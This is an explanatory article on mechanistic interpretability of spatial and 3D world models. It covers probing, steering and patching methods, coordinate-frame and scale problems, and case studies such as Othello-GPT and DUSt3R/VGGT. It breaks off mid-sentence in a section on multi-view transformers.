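# Mechanistic interpretability of spatial and 3D world models: what is known and what is hard

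## What spatial models are and how researchers look inside them

A spatial model is a neural network that reconstructs, generates, predicts or reasons about scenes in space. For example, one may build a 3D map of a courtyard from a few photographs, while another may generate video of an imaginary courtyard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Much of this research has dealt with language models. For spatial models, the main question is whether the network represents anything like a 3D scene internally, and in what form, because a network can produce a convincing picture or a correct answer without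 such a representation.

Many spatial models are also called world models, meaning networks that predict how an environment looks or changes, often given an action. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds them, traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term in AI. Ha and Schmidhuber used one network to compress what an agent sees and a second to predict how the compressed version changes over time (Xie, Tian and colleagues, *From 2D to 3D Cognition*, 2025). The term now covers systems with little in common. World Labs sorts them by output into renderers (pixels), simulators (the state of the world) and planners (actions). The training signal also matters for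 interpretability, because training against measured distances pushes a network to compute distance, while training to continue a video may or may not.

### Five kinds of model

Reconstruction models take photographs and return geometry. According to *VG3R* (2026), DUSt3R, an early example, takes a pair of images and predicts their point maps in a common coordinate frame. A point map is an image-shaped grid that gives a 3D position for every pixel. A coordinate frame is the origin and axes used to measure those positions, such as one camera's or the room's. The latest model in the related VGGT line is VGGT-Ω, from a group at Oxford and Meta (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It takes any number of images and returns, for each, a depth map and nine numbers for the camera: four for its rotation, three for its translation and two for its field of view. Rotation and translation make up the camera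 pose, which is where the camera stands and which way it points. Wang and colleagues trained the model mainly on known geometry, using about four million sequences with camera and depth annotations. In a further stage, they used 18 million unlabelled videos to train one copy of the network to match another's predictions.

3D generators produce a scene that a user can move around in, often from very little input. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) presents a model that accepts text, images, video or a coarse 3D layout and exports its worlds as Gaussian splats, meshes or video. A mesh describes a surface by vertices, edges and faces. Gaussian splats are a cloud of soft, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids that a renderer projects onto the image. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, Marble reached version 1.1 in April 2026, and World Labs released a newer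 model, Atlas, on 12 November. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a network that learns mainly from images and video, with camera positions or timestamps attached, and produces one frame at a time given all the earlier ones. A variant, Atlas-3D, also outputs depth maps and splats, but only after further training on smaller depth datasets. Whether a readable 3D output makes the network behind it any more readable is disputed.

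Video generators and interactive world models learn from video and output pixels. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* introduces the latest Genie model, which turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user explores in real time. Google explains that the network itself, rather than a game engine, produces the light on a wooden floor and the ball that starts rolling when someone bumps into it. World Labs argues that such renderers have no explicit understanding of 3D structure, citing a city that looks flawless from a drone but falls apart when the viewer tries to drive through it. That example concerns only the output, and a network could have a usable estimate of depth in its activations, the numbers it computes at one layer for one input, and still draw the street badly.

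Predictive models for control estimate the result of an action, so that a planner can compare several actions before taking one. Some predict images. Models in the JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) family, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learn to predict an encoder's activations for the missing part of the input rather than its pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies this approach to video. Xie and colleagues argue that JEPA encoders discard low-level geometric detail for efficiency. If they are right, researchers might recover little more than coarse positions from such a network.

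Language models and vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini, answer questions about space in words. They take text, or text with images, as input. Much of their training is predicting the next word, so it need not include distances or camera positions as targets.

These kinds of models overlap. *VG3R* starts from Wan2.1, a network trained to generate video, and adapts it with a small set of extra weights to estimate depth and camera parameters. This suggests the video generator already held information useful for estimating geometry, though the added training may have supplied part of it.

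### The parts of the network that matter here

Most of these systems are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a vector, called a patch token. CLIP-B/32, a common image encoder, works with about 50 patches per image, a figure that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give in *Prisma*, their toolkit for interpreting vision and video models. Each layer then computes something from the tokens and adds the result to them. For one token with vector x,

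x(next layer) = x + (what this layer computed).

This running vector is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information added by an early layer can stay available to later ones, and a researcher can follow one patch of a chair through every layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another's key sets an attention weight, and the first token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. When given several photographs, models in the VGGT line alternate between frame attention, which stays inside one image, and global attention, which spans all of them. *VersaQ-3D* (2026) explains that the network does this by rearranging the same tokens. It treats each image as its own sequence for frame attention and joins the patches of all the images into one long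 sequence for global attention. Cross-view attention is attention between tokens of different images.

VGGT-Ω adds seventeen tokens per image: one camera token and sixteen registers, which Wang and colleagues also call scene tokens. In a quarter of the global layers, only the registers exchange information across images, and they pass it on to the patches in the next frame-attention layer. Wang and colleagues intend this bottleneck to make the registers collect information about the whole scene, so the registers are an obvious place to look for a representation of it.

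Many generators use diffusion. During training, the network learns to remove noise from images or video. To generate, it starts from noise and removes the noise over repeated passes, called denoising steps. Each activation therefore has a step number as well as a layer and a token, and a feature of the scene may be present at one step and absent at another.

### Does the model know how far away the chair is?

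Suppose a network receives a photograph of a chair three metres from the camera. The distance is decodable if a probe can recover it from the network's activations, and it is used if changing it in the activations changes the output in the expected way. These definitions replace the question of whether the network "knows" the distance, which is too vague to test.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from frozen activations. To build one for the chair, a researcher runs the network on thousands of photographs with measured distances, records the activation h of a patch token on the chair at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

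estimated distance = w · h + b

comes close to the truth. This is a linear probe, because it uses only a weighted sum. The researcher then tests it on rooms that played no part in the fitting, and repeats the exercise at every layer to see where the distance becomes readable.

*MeRM* (2026) introduces a network that reconstructs meshes from several views and runs this experiment on it at full scale. The researchers froze the network and trained a five-layer probe at each of the 24 encoder layers and each of the 12 layers of the module that combines the views. Each probe had to predict the position in the room of the surface point shown in each patch. They report that no encoder layer alone produces the position consolidated across views, and conclude that the encoder locates surfaces within each view while the later module fuses them into one structure.

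A probe can predict distance accurately even if the network never computes distance or never uses it. Suppose the chair probe is accurate to ten centimetres. In ordinary indoor photographs, a chair further away looks smaller, and its legs meet the floor higher up in the image. If the activation contains only the chair's apparent size and vertical position, a probe trained on measured distances can still combine the two into a fair estimate of distance. The probe has then done a calculation that the network never did. The network may also compute the distance without any later layer using it. For example, a captioning model might write "a wooden chair by a window" whether the chair is three metres away or five.

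Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, so researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses. This caution applies to *MeRM*'s division of labour and to *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (Ziliotto et al., 2026). Ziliotto et al. trained a classifier on frozen VGGT features to predict which views show the same surfaces, and they describe the late layers, layer 17 in particular, as "decisive co-visibility reasoners". A classifier's score alone would support only the weaker claim that overlap is easiest to read at layer 17.

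Better test data solves part of the problem. Photographs of a doll's chair, or of a chair on a stage, break the usual link between size, height and distance, so a probe that relies on that link will fail on them. But researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses the distance.

Steering does this by adding a chosen direction to them. For the linear probe above, the smallest edit that raises its reading by δ metres is

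h′ = h + δ w / ‖w‖²,

because the dot product of w with itself is ‖w‖². If δ is one metre and the network's depth map now places the chair one metre further back, with the rest of the room where it was, then the network uses that direction for distance. The experiment needs a matched control, a comparison edit of equal size but without the hypothesised content, such as a random direction of the same length. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output somehow.

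Activation patching does not require picking a direction in activation space. The researcher photographs the room with the chair at three metres and again with it at five, runs the network on both photographs, and copies the chair's activations at one layer from the second run into the first. If the output moves to five metres, the copied activations carry whatever the network relies on to place the chair. They also carry the chair's apparent size, so a careful researcher would use a larger chair at five metres to keep that size the same. As Sharkey and colleagues note, patching identifies only what matters for the difference between two inputs. If the walls are the same in both photographs, the researcher learns nothing about how the network uses them.

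Given two images of the room, the network could triangulate the chair's distance by comparing where the chair appears in each, or it could guess the distance from one image and ignore the other. Researchers can test which it does with attention knockout. They set chosen attention weights to zero, here the ones that carry information about the chair from the second image's tokens to the first's, and measure how much worse the output gets. If the error in distance grows, the network was using the second view. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may have arrived through a register, a neighbouring patch or an earlier layer. Every type of intervention can also put a network into states that never arise in normal operation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that this alone may cause odd behaviour.

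Everything so far begins with a quantity that the researcher chose in advance. Sparse dictionaries are a way to look for structure without doing so. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of the non-zero coefficients z. The hope is that one direction responds to chairs and another to, say, things within reach. Distance is an awkward case, because it varies continuously and an SAE may break it into separate units for near, middling and far. Block-sparse featurisers, whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions, are one response. Reconstruction error is a problem even in language models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of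 a 16-million-unit dictionary, and the model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary unit that seems to track distance also needs the same causal tests as a probe direction.

All of these methods require access to the network's internals. Outsiders can't yet use them on Atlas, because World Labs plans to release the model's code and weights in early 2027.

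### What form a scene could take

A network that demonstrably uses the distance to the chair could still represent the room in at least five plausible forms, which lead to different predictions.

The most literal candidate for what the network stores is a point map in a shared coordinate frame. If the network stores one, a single probe should read the same three coordinates from patches showing the same chair leg in two photographs, wherever the second camera stood. In VGGT-Ω, the camera and register tokens mark one image as the reference. If the stored frame belongs to that image's camera, choosing a different reference should move every stored position by the same rigid motion.

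A network might instead keep depth and camera pose apart and combine them only when it needs to. The position X of a surface point in the shared frame follows from

X = R(d r) + t,

where d is the depth at a pixel, r the direction in which that pixel looks (scaled to unit depth), and R and t the camera's orientation and position. On this account a probe should recover depth from the patch tokens well before it can recover a position in the room. Editing the pose should carry every point in that view along together, while editing the chair's depth should slide the chair alone along its line of sight. VGGT-Ω outputs depth and pose, but its training also penalises errors in point maps, so the output format does not settle the internal one.

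A model could also infer geometry from correspondences, without storing a scene. A correspondence is a pair of image locations, one in each view, that show the same 3D point. If the model relies on these, cross-view attention should link matching patches, and cutting those links should ruin the reconstruction. Such a model would have no correspondences to use if two photographs showed no surface in common. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that 3D foundation models show an emergent ability to reason about non-overlapping views, which is evidence that matching is not the whole explanation.

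A model that answers in words may need only a list of objects and relations, such as "the chair is to the left of the table". Editing such a list would change "left" to "right" without moving anything by a specific distance, and the model would answer questions about metres based on typical rooms. Some causal evidence points this way. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) describes work by Kang and colleagues, who identified vectors they call spatial IDs, which vision-language models use to tie locations to words. They found that editing these vectors can flip the model's answer. According to the same paper, such research has mostly concerned positions on the flat image grid. It is still unknown whether the later layers build a scene that does not depend on the viewpoint.

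The remaining candidate is a set of rules for how appearance changes from one view to the next, with no persistent representation of the scene. In this case, the network has learned how a chair's outline changes when the camera moves slightly to the right, and it applies that rule at each frame. Short camera movements should look fine, but when the camera turns to the window and back, the chair may reappear in another place or with a different number of legs. A probe for room position that works along one camera path should fail on another.

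A network can mix these forms, or hold one in its early layers and another in its late ones. Some forms are hard to tell apart by probing. Depth and pose together contain all the information in a point map, so a flexible enough probe will recover a point map from a network that stores only depth and pose. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by editing the camera pose in the activations. The chair's position in the room should change if the network derives it from pose, and stay the same if the network stores it directly.

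## Why 3D scenes are harder to find inside a network than words

Researchers need a dependable way to read and edit activations to tell whether a network stores a point map, separate depth and pose, or a list of objects. Most existing methods come from work on text. Sharkey and colleagues note that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered convolutional networks for images, BERT-based text transformers, and GPT-based text transformers, and they consider it an open question how far the findings carry over to other models. Spatial models present seven obstacles, some from geometry itself and some from how companies train and release the networks.

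### No vocabulary to read activations against

A language model ends with a matrix, the unembedding, that turns the last activation into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can apply that matrix at an earlier layer and see which words score highest so far. This method, the logit lens, needs no training or labels, but it is only approximate. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear among the top words. Layers can also represent the same thing differently. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) describes a variant, the tuned lens, that corrects for this by fitting a linear map and an offset for each layer.

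A patch token in a reconstruction model can't be scored against a vocabulary, because the model outputs depths or positions, which can take any value. Researchers therefore have to train a separate readout for each quantity and each layer, as they have done for every token in reconstruction models such as DUSt3R. Each readout needs labelled data and raises the usual doubts about probes.

Attempts to interpret image tokens using words have had mixed results. CLIP and SigLIP are trained to match images with captions, so researchers can compare each patch token with the vector for a word and map where the match is strong. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that these maps typically come out inverted. It also gives a proof that a transformer's intermediate tokens need not decode sensibly, and attributes sensible decoding, where it occurs, to training conditions.

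Visual tokens are easier to interpret in vision-language models, because they pass through a language model that has a vocabulary. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens covering a plate are uninformative in the early layers and decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. These words describe the plate but not its location.

Hidden states can also be read out as pictures. *The Elephant in the Question* introduces V-LENS, which translates hidden states into images in models that generate both images and text. An earlier method, Diffusion Lens, did something similar for text encoders using a separate diffusion model. A picture can show a chair on the left without a word for it. However, the image generator may add a plausible layout that the hidden state did not contain.

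### Positions depend on a coordinate frame

Suppose a camera stands in the corner of a large hall, and "depth in the hall" means distance from that corner along the long wall. Two chairs straight ahead of the camera, at four and eight metres, have camera coordinates (0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 8), where the third number is the distance ahead. If the camera faces along the long wall, the chairs' depths in the hall are also 4 and 8. If the camera is turned 90 degrees and two chairs are placed at the same distances in front of it, their camera coordinates are the same as before, but their depths in the hall are both 0.

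Suppose too that the network's activation contains the distance ahead and the camera's heading, each along its own direction. A linear probe can only add a term for distance to a term for heading. When the camera faces along the long wall, moving from four metres to eight must raise the total by 4. After the turn, the same move must raise it by 0. The distance term changes by the same amount in both cases, so no sum can satisfy both. The correct rule for a chair straight ahead is a product,

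depth in the hall = z cos θ,

where z is the distance ahead and θ is the angle through which the camera has turned. The linear probe fails even though the activation contains everything needed for the answer.

The failure can also be hard to notice. The best-fitting sum for these four chairs gives depths of 5, 7, −1 and 1 metres, while the true depths are 4, 8, 0 and 0. Every prediction is off by a metre, but R², the share of the variation in the true depths that the predictions account for, is 0.91, which many readers would take as a success.

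Camera movement is easier to handle than rotation, because moving the camera without turning it only adds a constant to every position. Each observer in a scene also introduces another rotation. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), a method for answering questions such as what lies to the left "from the man's perspective", defines a frame by an origin and a rotation matrix and explicitly converts the scene's points into it. It needs a separate network to estimate which way the man is facing. A researcher who probes for "left" without specifying whose left may be averaging over several frames. Words such as "here" are similarly ambiguous, but "Paris" refers to the same city whichever way the reader is facing.

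### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers ran into a version of the same problem in a model of the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The training data included only the moves, not the state of the board. On games outside that data, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

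Li and colleagues tested whether the Othello network tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. The team then edited the activations until the probe's classification of one disc changed, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the network represented the board and used that representation, but that the representation was not linear.

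That last conclusion depended on the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The researchers could then flip a disc simply by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

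The arithmetic is the same as for the chairs. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then the product of the two numbers gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Depth in the hall is likewise the product of z and cos θ, so whose turn it is corresponds to the camera's heading. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong frame for the quantity being probed.

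Finding the right frame did not explain the whole network. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model had often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board could be read. The model may use a shortcut on crowded boards, although editing the board representation still changed its moves in the endgame.

### A strong probe can do the geometry itself

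One response to a failed linear probe is to use a stronger probe. Li and colleagues' probe with a hidden layer probably succeeded because it could calculate the absolute colour itself by combining relative colour with whose turn it was.

A probe is more likely to compute the answer itself when the model is spatial, because turning depth and camera pose into a position takes only a few multiplications. A probe with its own attention, which some studies of video generators use, can also match points between frames. Comparing against a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did, rules out that the probe is working from the raw input alone. It does not show whether the trained network had already represented the scene or only supplied information from which the probe could compute it.

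Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input could support. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, Garg's floor used only who had placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips, and reached an accuracy of 0.80. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, so it gave no evidence that the network computed flips. The linear mine-and-yours probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the range above its floor.

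Garg also re-examined Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known 2024 finding that Llama-2's activations encode the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, a baseline that used only the spelling of the names reached an R² of 0.61. The published probes scored well above that, at 0.88 and 0.91 for two sizes of the model. For places within New York City, the baseline scored 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so those scores don't show whether the probes found a map of the city or only cues such as borough names in the text.

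The same check would work for the chair. If its apparent size and its height in the picture predict distance with an R² of 0.80, and a probe on the activations reaches 0.85, the probe has recovered at most a quarter of what was left to find, assuming a maximum R² of 1. Garg's measure doesn't test whether the network uses the information, so it complements interventions but can't replace them.

### Photographs do not fix the scale

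The ceiling is a problem of its own for distance. A camera records a point at horizontal position X and distance Z at the image position

u = f X / Z,

where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged. A photograph of a hall and a photograph of a perfect half-size model of it, taken from half as far away, are therefore identical. A second photograph does not help unless something reveals the distance between the two cameras, because that distance shrinks with the model too.

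A network that reports metres from ordinary photographs must get the scale from somewhere else, such as the usual height of a chair or the habits of whoever collected the training data. In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling on a probe's score is exactly 1. The ceiling for absolute distance is lower, and nobody knows by how much for a given set of photographs. Garg calls this weak identification, meaning that the input reveals too little about the target, and shows in a small synthetic task how it can mislead. After a change in the data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered barely changed, but the drop in R² alone could be mistaken for a worse representation.

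A probe's low score at predicting distances in metres might reflect a limit of the photographs rather than of the network. Probing for ratios, such as whether one chair is twice as far away as another, partly avoids this problem. It also separates working out the shape of the scene from recognising furniture of a familiar size, two abilities that a score in metres mixes together.

### Objects spread over tokens, and space is continuous

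A name like "Paris" takes up one or a few tokens, and an Othello move takes up exactly one. In an image, a nearby chair may cover dozens of patches, while a distant one may share a single patch with the floor and the wall. If there are two photographs of the same chair, its leg appears in two sets of tokens.

Having several copies of the same information makes edits hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes a chair's distance in ten of its twelve patches and the depth map stays the same. The network may not use that information, or it may have restored the old value from the other two patches. Copies mattered even in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues expected an edit at one layer to have little effect because later layers would draw on earlier, unedited activations, so they edited the last token's activations at every layer from a chosen layer onwards.

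Space, unlike words, is also continuous, so some sequence models divide it into bins and give each bin its own token. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, using 7,000 bins for each coordinate. Each bin started with an unrelated random vector, so the initial vectors did not encode that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

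Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the vectors it had after training on 20 billion tokens. The best linear direction for each coordinate reached an R² of about 0.86. The coarse layout was right, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. In smaller experiments on a single coordinate, with V bins and D training tokens, the error followed

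1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so finer bins require disproportionately more data. A sparse autoencoder that splits distance into separate units creates a similar problem for the researcher, even when the network itself has kept distance whole.

### Computation also runs over steps and imagined futures

A network with 12 layers and 50 patches has 600 places where a researcher might look for a chair in the scene. If the same network generates 16 frames over 50 denoising steps, there are 480,000. Testing each one at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 24,000 false positives. Researchers have had to search over layers and denoising steps together to trace a single failure in a model that turns point clouds into surfaces.

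Language models also produce long outputs, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that research has concentrated on predictions at a single time step. The software reflects this focus. TransformerLens, a widely used library, names every activation in a language model so that researchers can record or overwrite it. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that such tools assume a stack of attention blocks working on a sequence of tokens. The tools have no built-in way to represent an action, a step in an environment or a rollout, which is a chain of predicted future states. Researchers therefore rewrite the same analyses for each new world model, which makes the results hard to compare.

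WorldModelLens requires every model to provide the same four functions. One encodes an observation into an internal state, one advances that state (taking an action if the model uses actions), one supplies a starting state, and one draws a sample when the state is random. Each model also comes with a list of which of five optional parts it has, such as a decoder that produces images or a component that predicts rewards. An analysis checks this list and skips whatever is missing, so the same code can run on models that share almost no internal design.

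The interface labels each activation with a component name and a time. A researcher could overwrite the activation that seems to hold a ball's position at step 2, replay the rest of the rollout, and see where the model predicts the ball will be at step 10. A researcher can also start from a chosen state, have the model predict a future without further observations, and record every activation.

Challagundla and colleagues provide adapters for nine models but analyse only I-JEPA in depth. I-JEPA is an image model that takes no actions, so the demonstration does not test the features for actions and rollouts. For each of the four layers in I-JEPA's predictor, they compared the patches that received the most attention with those that mattered most according to integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output. The two rankings agreed weakly at best, and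 in three layers the agreement was indistinguishable from zero. Attention weights may therefore be a misleading guide to which patches a model matches between views.

Adding the interface without using it slowed I-JEPA by about 12%, while recording every activation made each step take 6.7 times as long. The interface does not yet cover denoising, because it gives each activation only one time index and a diffusion world model would need a second for the denoising passes within each frame.

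### True labels and open weights are scarce

Vafa and colleagues point out that evaluating a world model requires a domain where researchers know the true state. They use simulated orbits, Othello, and movement along a short line. For Othello, a short program can replay a game and label every square at every move. In a real room, a depth sensor measures only visible surfaces, with some noise, and records nothing about the back of a chair. Only a simulator provides the exact position of everything, including what is hidden.

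A probe fitted to rendered images of simulated rooms may rely on features of the renderer, such as unusually clean shadows, and fail on photographs. Generated scenes pose a bigger problem because a video of an imaginary courtyard has no true depth. The researcher has to estimate the depth with another network, and then can't easily tell that network's errors from the generator's.

Researchers cannot do this work on closed models such as Atlas. Replicas are only a partial substitute, because a mechanism found in a replica may not exist in the original. Some WorldModelLens adapters, for example, reimplement an architecture instead of loading the published weights.

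### Accurate predictions without a coherent world

Judging a model by its predictions alone avoids these difficulties but can mislead. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

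They then trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. They used two tests to check whether the models had learned a coherent map. The compression test measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination. The distinction test measures whether it allows different continuations from different places when the valid continuations differ. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on both.

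| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Probes could decode the taxi's location at least 91% of the time from models that usually treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Routes from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, gave a far better reconstruction, so occasional errors do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

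The flaws also had practical effects. Forcing a random detour on 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with detours on 75% of turns, perhaps because its training included more unusual situations.

These scores depend on the threshold used to decide which continuations count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes testing with adversarial sequences, which avoids sensitive thresholds. It likewise warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a network has a sound world model.

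The orbit model failed in a different way. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for formulas that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not involve distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

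Experiments with Othello models suggest that a network may keep only enough information about the board to determine the legal next moves. Models trained to output the board often produced one that contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A video generator could likewise keep just enough information about a room to draw the next frame. However, these experiments measure how a network adapts to a new task and do not directly show what its activations contain. They are therefore compatible with the finding that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using a board state that can be read from its activations.

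### What geometry makes easier

The dispute over orbits also shows an advantage of studying physical space, where known laws can suggest what to look for inside a network. Liu and colleagues suspected that a transformer might predict orbits without computing forces, and they used Kepler's laws to identify other quantities to look for. They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates instead of bins. A model given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but forces with an R² of only about 0.9. A model limited to two positions encoded forces better, at 0.999, than the ellipse, at about 0.9.

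Someone who probed the first model only for forces might have concluded that it had no proper world model, although it had learned a different and equally lawful description. The experiment does not show that Vafa and colleagues' original network did the same, because the data and training differed. Liu and colleagues also used only linear probes, so they established what can be decoded from the models, but not what the models use.

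Few questions about language have alternatives this exact. No equation specifies how much an activation should change when a sentence becomes more ironic, and even the labels can be doubtful. Garg found that the wording of role-played conversations predicts the user's age, gender, education and social status with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98, about as well as published probes on the model's activations. Researchers can remove such cues from rendered scenes one at a time.

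Researchers can also use geometry to predict the size of an effect before running the experiment. If a network stores the distance ahead and the camera's heading separately, and combines them to compute a position, then editing the heading by 60 degrees should halve the depths of the two chairs in the hall, from 4 and 8 metres to 2 and 4. A result of 3 and 7 would contradict that account, even though both depths had decreased as expected.

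## DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3: a reconstruction decoded at every layer

Reconstruction models avoid some of these obstacles. They output depths or positions in a known coordinate frame, so researchers can train probes to predict the same quantities from earlier layers. In *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, Gaubil, Starý and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. The probes produce a rough 3D reconstruction at every layer, which shows how the estimate changes from layer to layer.

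### How the three models work

All three models first encode each image separately. A multi-view transformer then processes the images together, and output heads turn its tokens into geometry. The transformer has cross-view attention, single-view attention, which stays within one image, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP processes each token separately, using a stack of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions in between.

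*DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) processes both photographs with the same encoder, then gives each its own branch of the multi-view transformer. Every block in a branch applies single-view attention, cross-view attention and an MLP, in that order. The network predicts a point map for each photograph, both in the coordinate frame of the first camera, whose image is the reference view. The architecture doesn't enforce the rules of perspective, so the network has to learn them from a loss that measures the distance between predicted and true points, after dividing each set of points by its average distance from the origin.

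VGGT has about 1.2 billion parameters and takes from one to hundreds of images as input. It alternates 24 layers of frame attention with 24 layers of global attention, which Gaubil and colleagues classify as single-view and cross-view attention. It predicts camera parameters, depth maps and point maps, although the point maps can be computed from the other two. Wang and colleagues found that training the model to predict all three improved accuracy. They also got more accurate points by computing them from the predicted depth maps and camera parameters than by using the predicted point maps directly.

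Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything 3*, used a single pretrained image transformer, DINOv2, and rearranged its tokens at some layers so that attention spans all the images. For each pixel, the model outputs a depth D and a ray with origin t and direction v, which give the position

X = t + D v.

The Depth Anything 3 paper describes a design in which the first two-thirds of the layers attend only within each image. But in the released model that Gaubil and colleagues tested, the first third of the layers serves as the encoder and the rest as the multi-view transformer.

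### A probe that reads one patch at a time

Gaubil and colleagues froze each model and trained five-layer MLP probes at every layer to turn a single patch token into 3D positions for the pixels in that patch. They used one probe for the reference view and another for the remaining views, and both predicted positions in the first camera's frame. They trained the probes on 100,000 images rendered from HM3D, a set of large 3D environments, and tested them on 500 image pairs from other HM3D scenes.

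The probe reads one token at a time, so it can't compare the two images. If the second image shows a chair, placing it in the first camera's coordinate frame requires information about where the second camera was relative to the first. Unless assuming a typical camera position happens to work, the probe can succeed only if earlier layers have already added that information to the chair's token.

The probe can still combine depth and pose within a token, so the experiment can't distinguish a network that stores a point map from one that stores depth and pose separately.

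Using a linear probe would have prevented most of this arithmetic, but linear probes produced much messier point maps, and their error fell more slowly from block to block. They probably did worse for the same reason as with the chairs in the hall. Probes with more than five layers did no better than those with five.

The error curves were smooth when the probe read the residual stream after each layer had added its output, but irregular when it read only that output. One would expect this if each layer supplies a correction, because a correction alone doesn't specify a position.

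### Three errors and a share of the credit

Gaubil and colleagues measured three errors:

- The overall error is the distance between a predicted point and the true one, divided by the true point's distance from the first camera, after matching the scale of the two reconstructions.
- The aligned error is the same quantity after rotating and shifting each view's points as a rigid whole to fit the truth as closely as possible. It measures shape and ignores placement.
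- The between-view error compares the positions that the two images give for the same physical point.

Suppose a chair leg is three metres from the first camera, and the probe for the second view places it 0.3 metres too far to the left. The overall error at that point is 0.1. If everything in the second view is shifted by the same 0.3 metres, the aligned error is zero because the shape is right, but the between-view error is still about 0.1 if the first view has the leg in the correct place. If the probe instead reconstructed a flat wall as curved, the aligned error would rise wherever the view was placed.

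To divide the credit among the types of layer, they added up the change in error at every layer of one type and divided it by the total change across the multi-view transformer:

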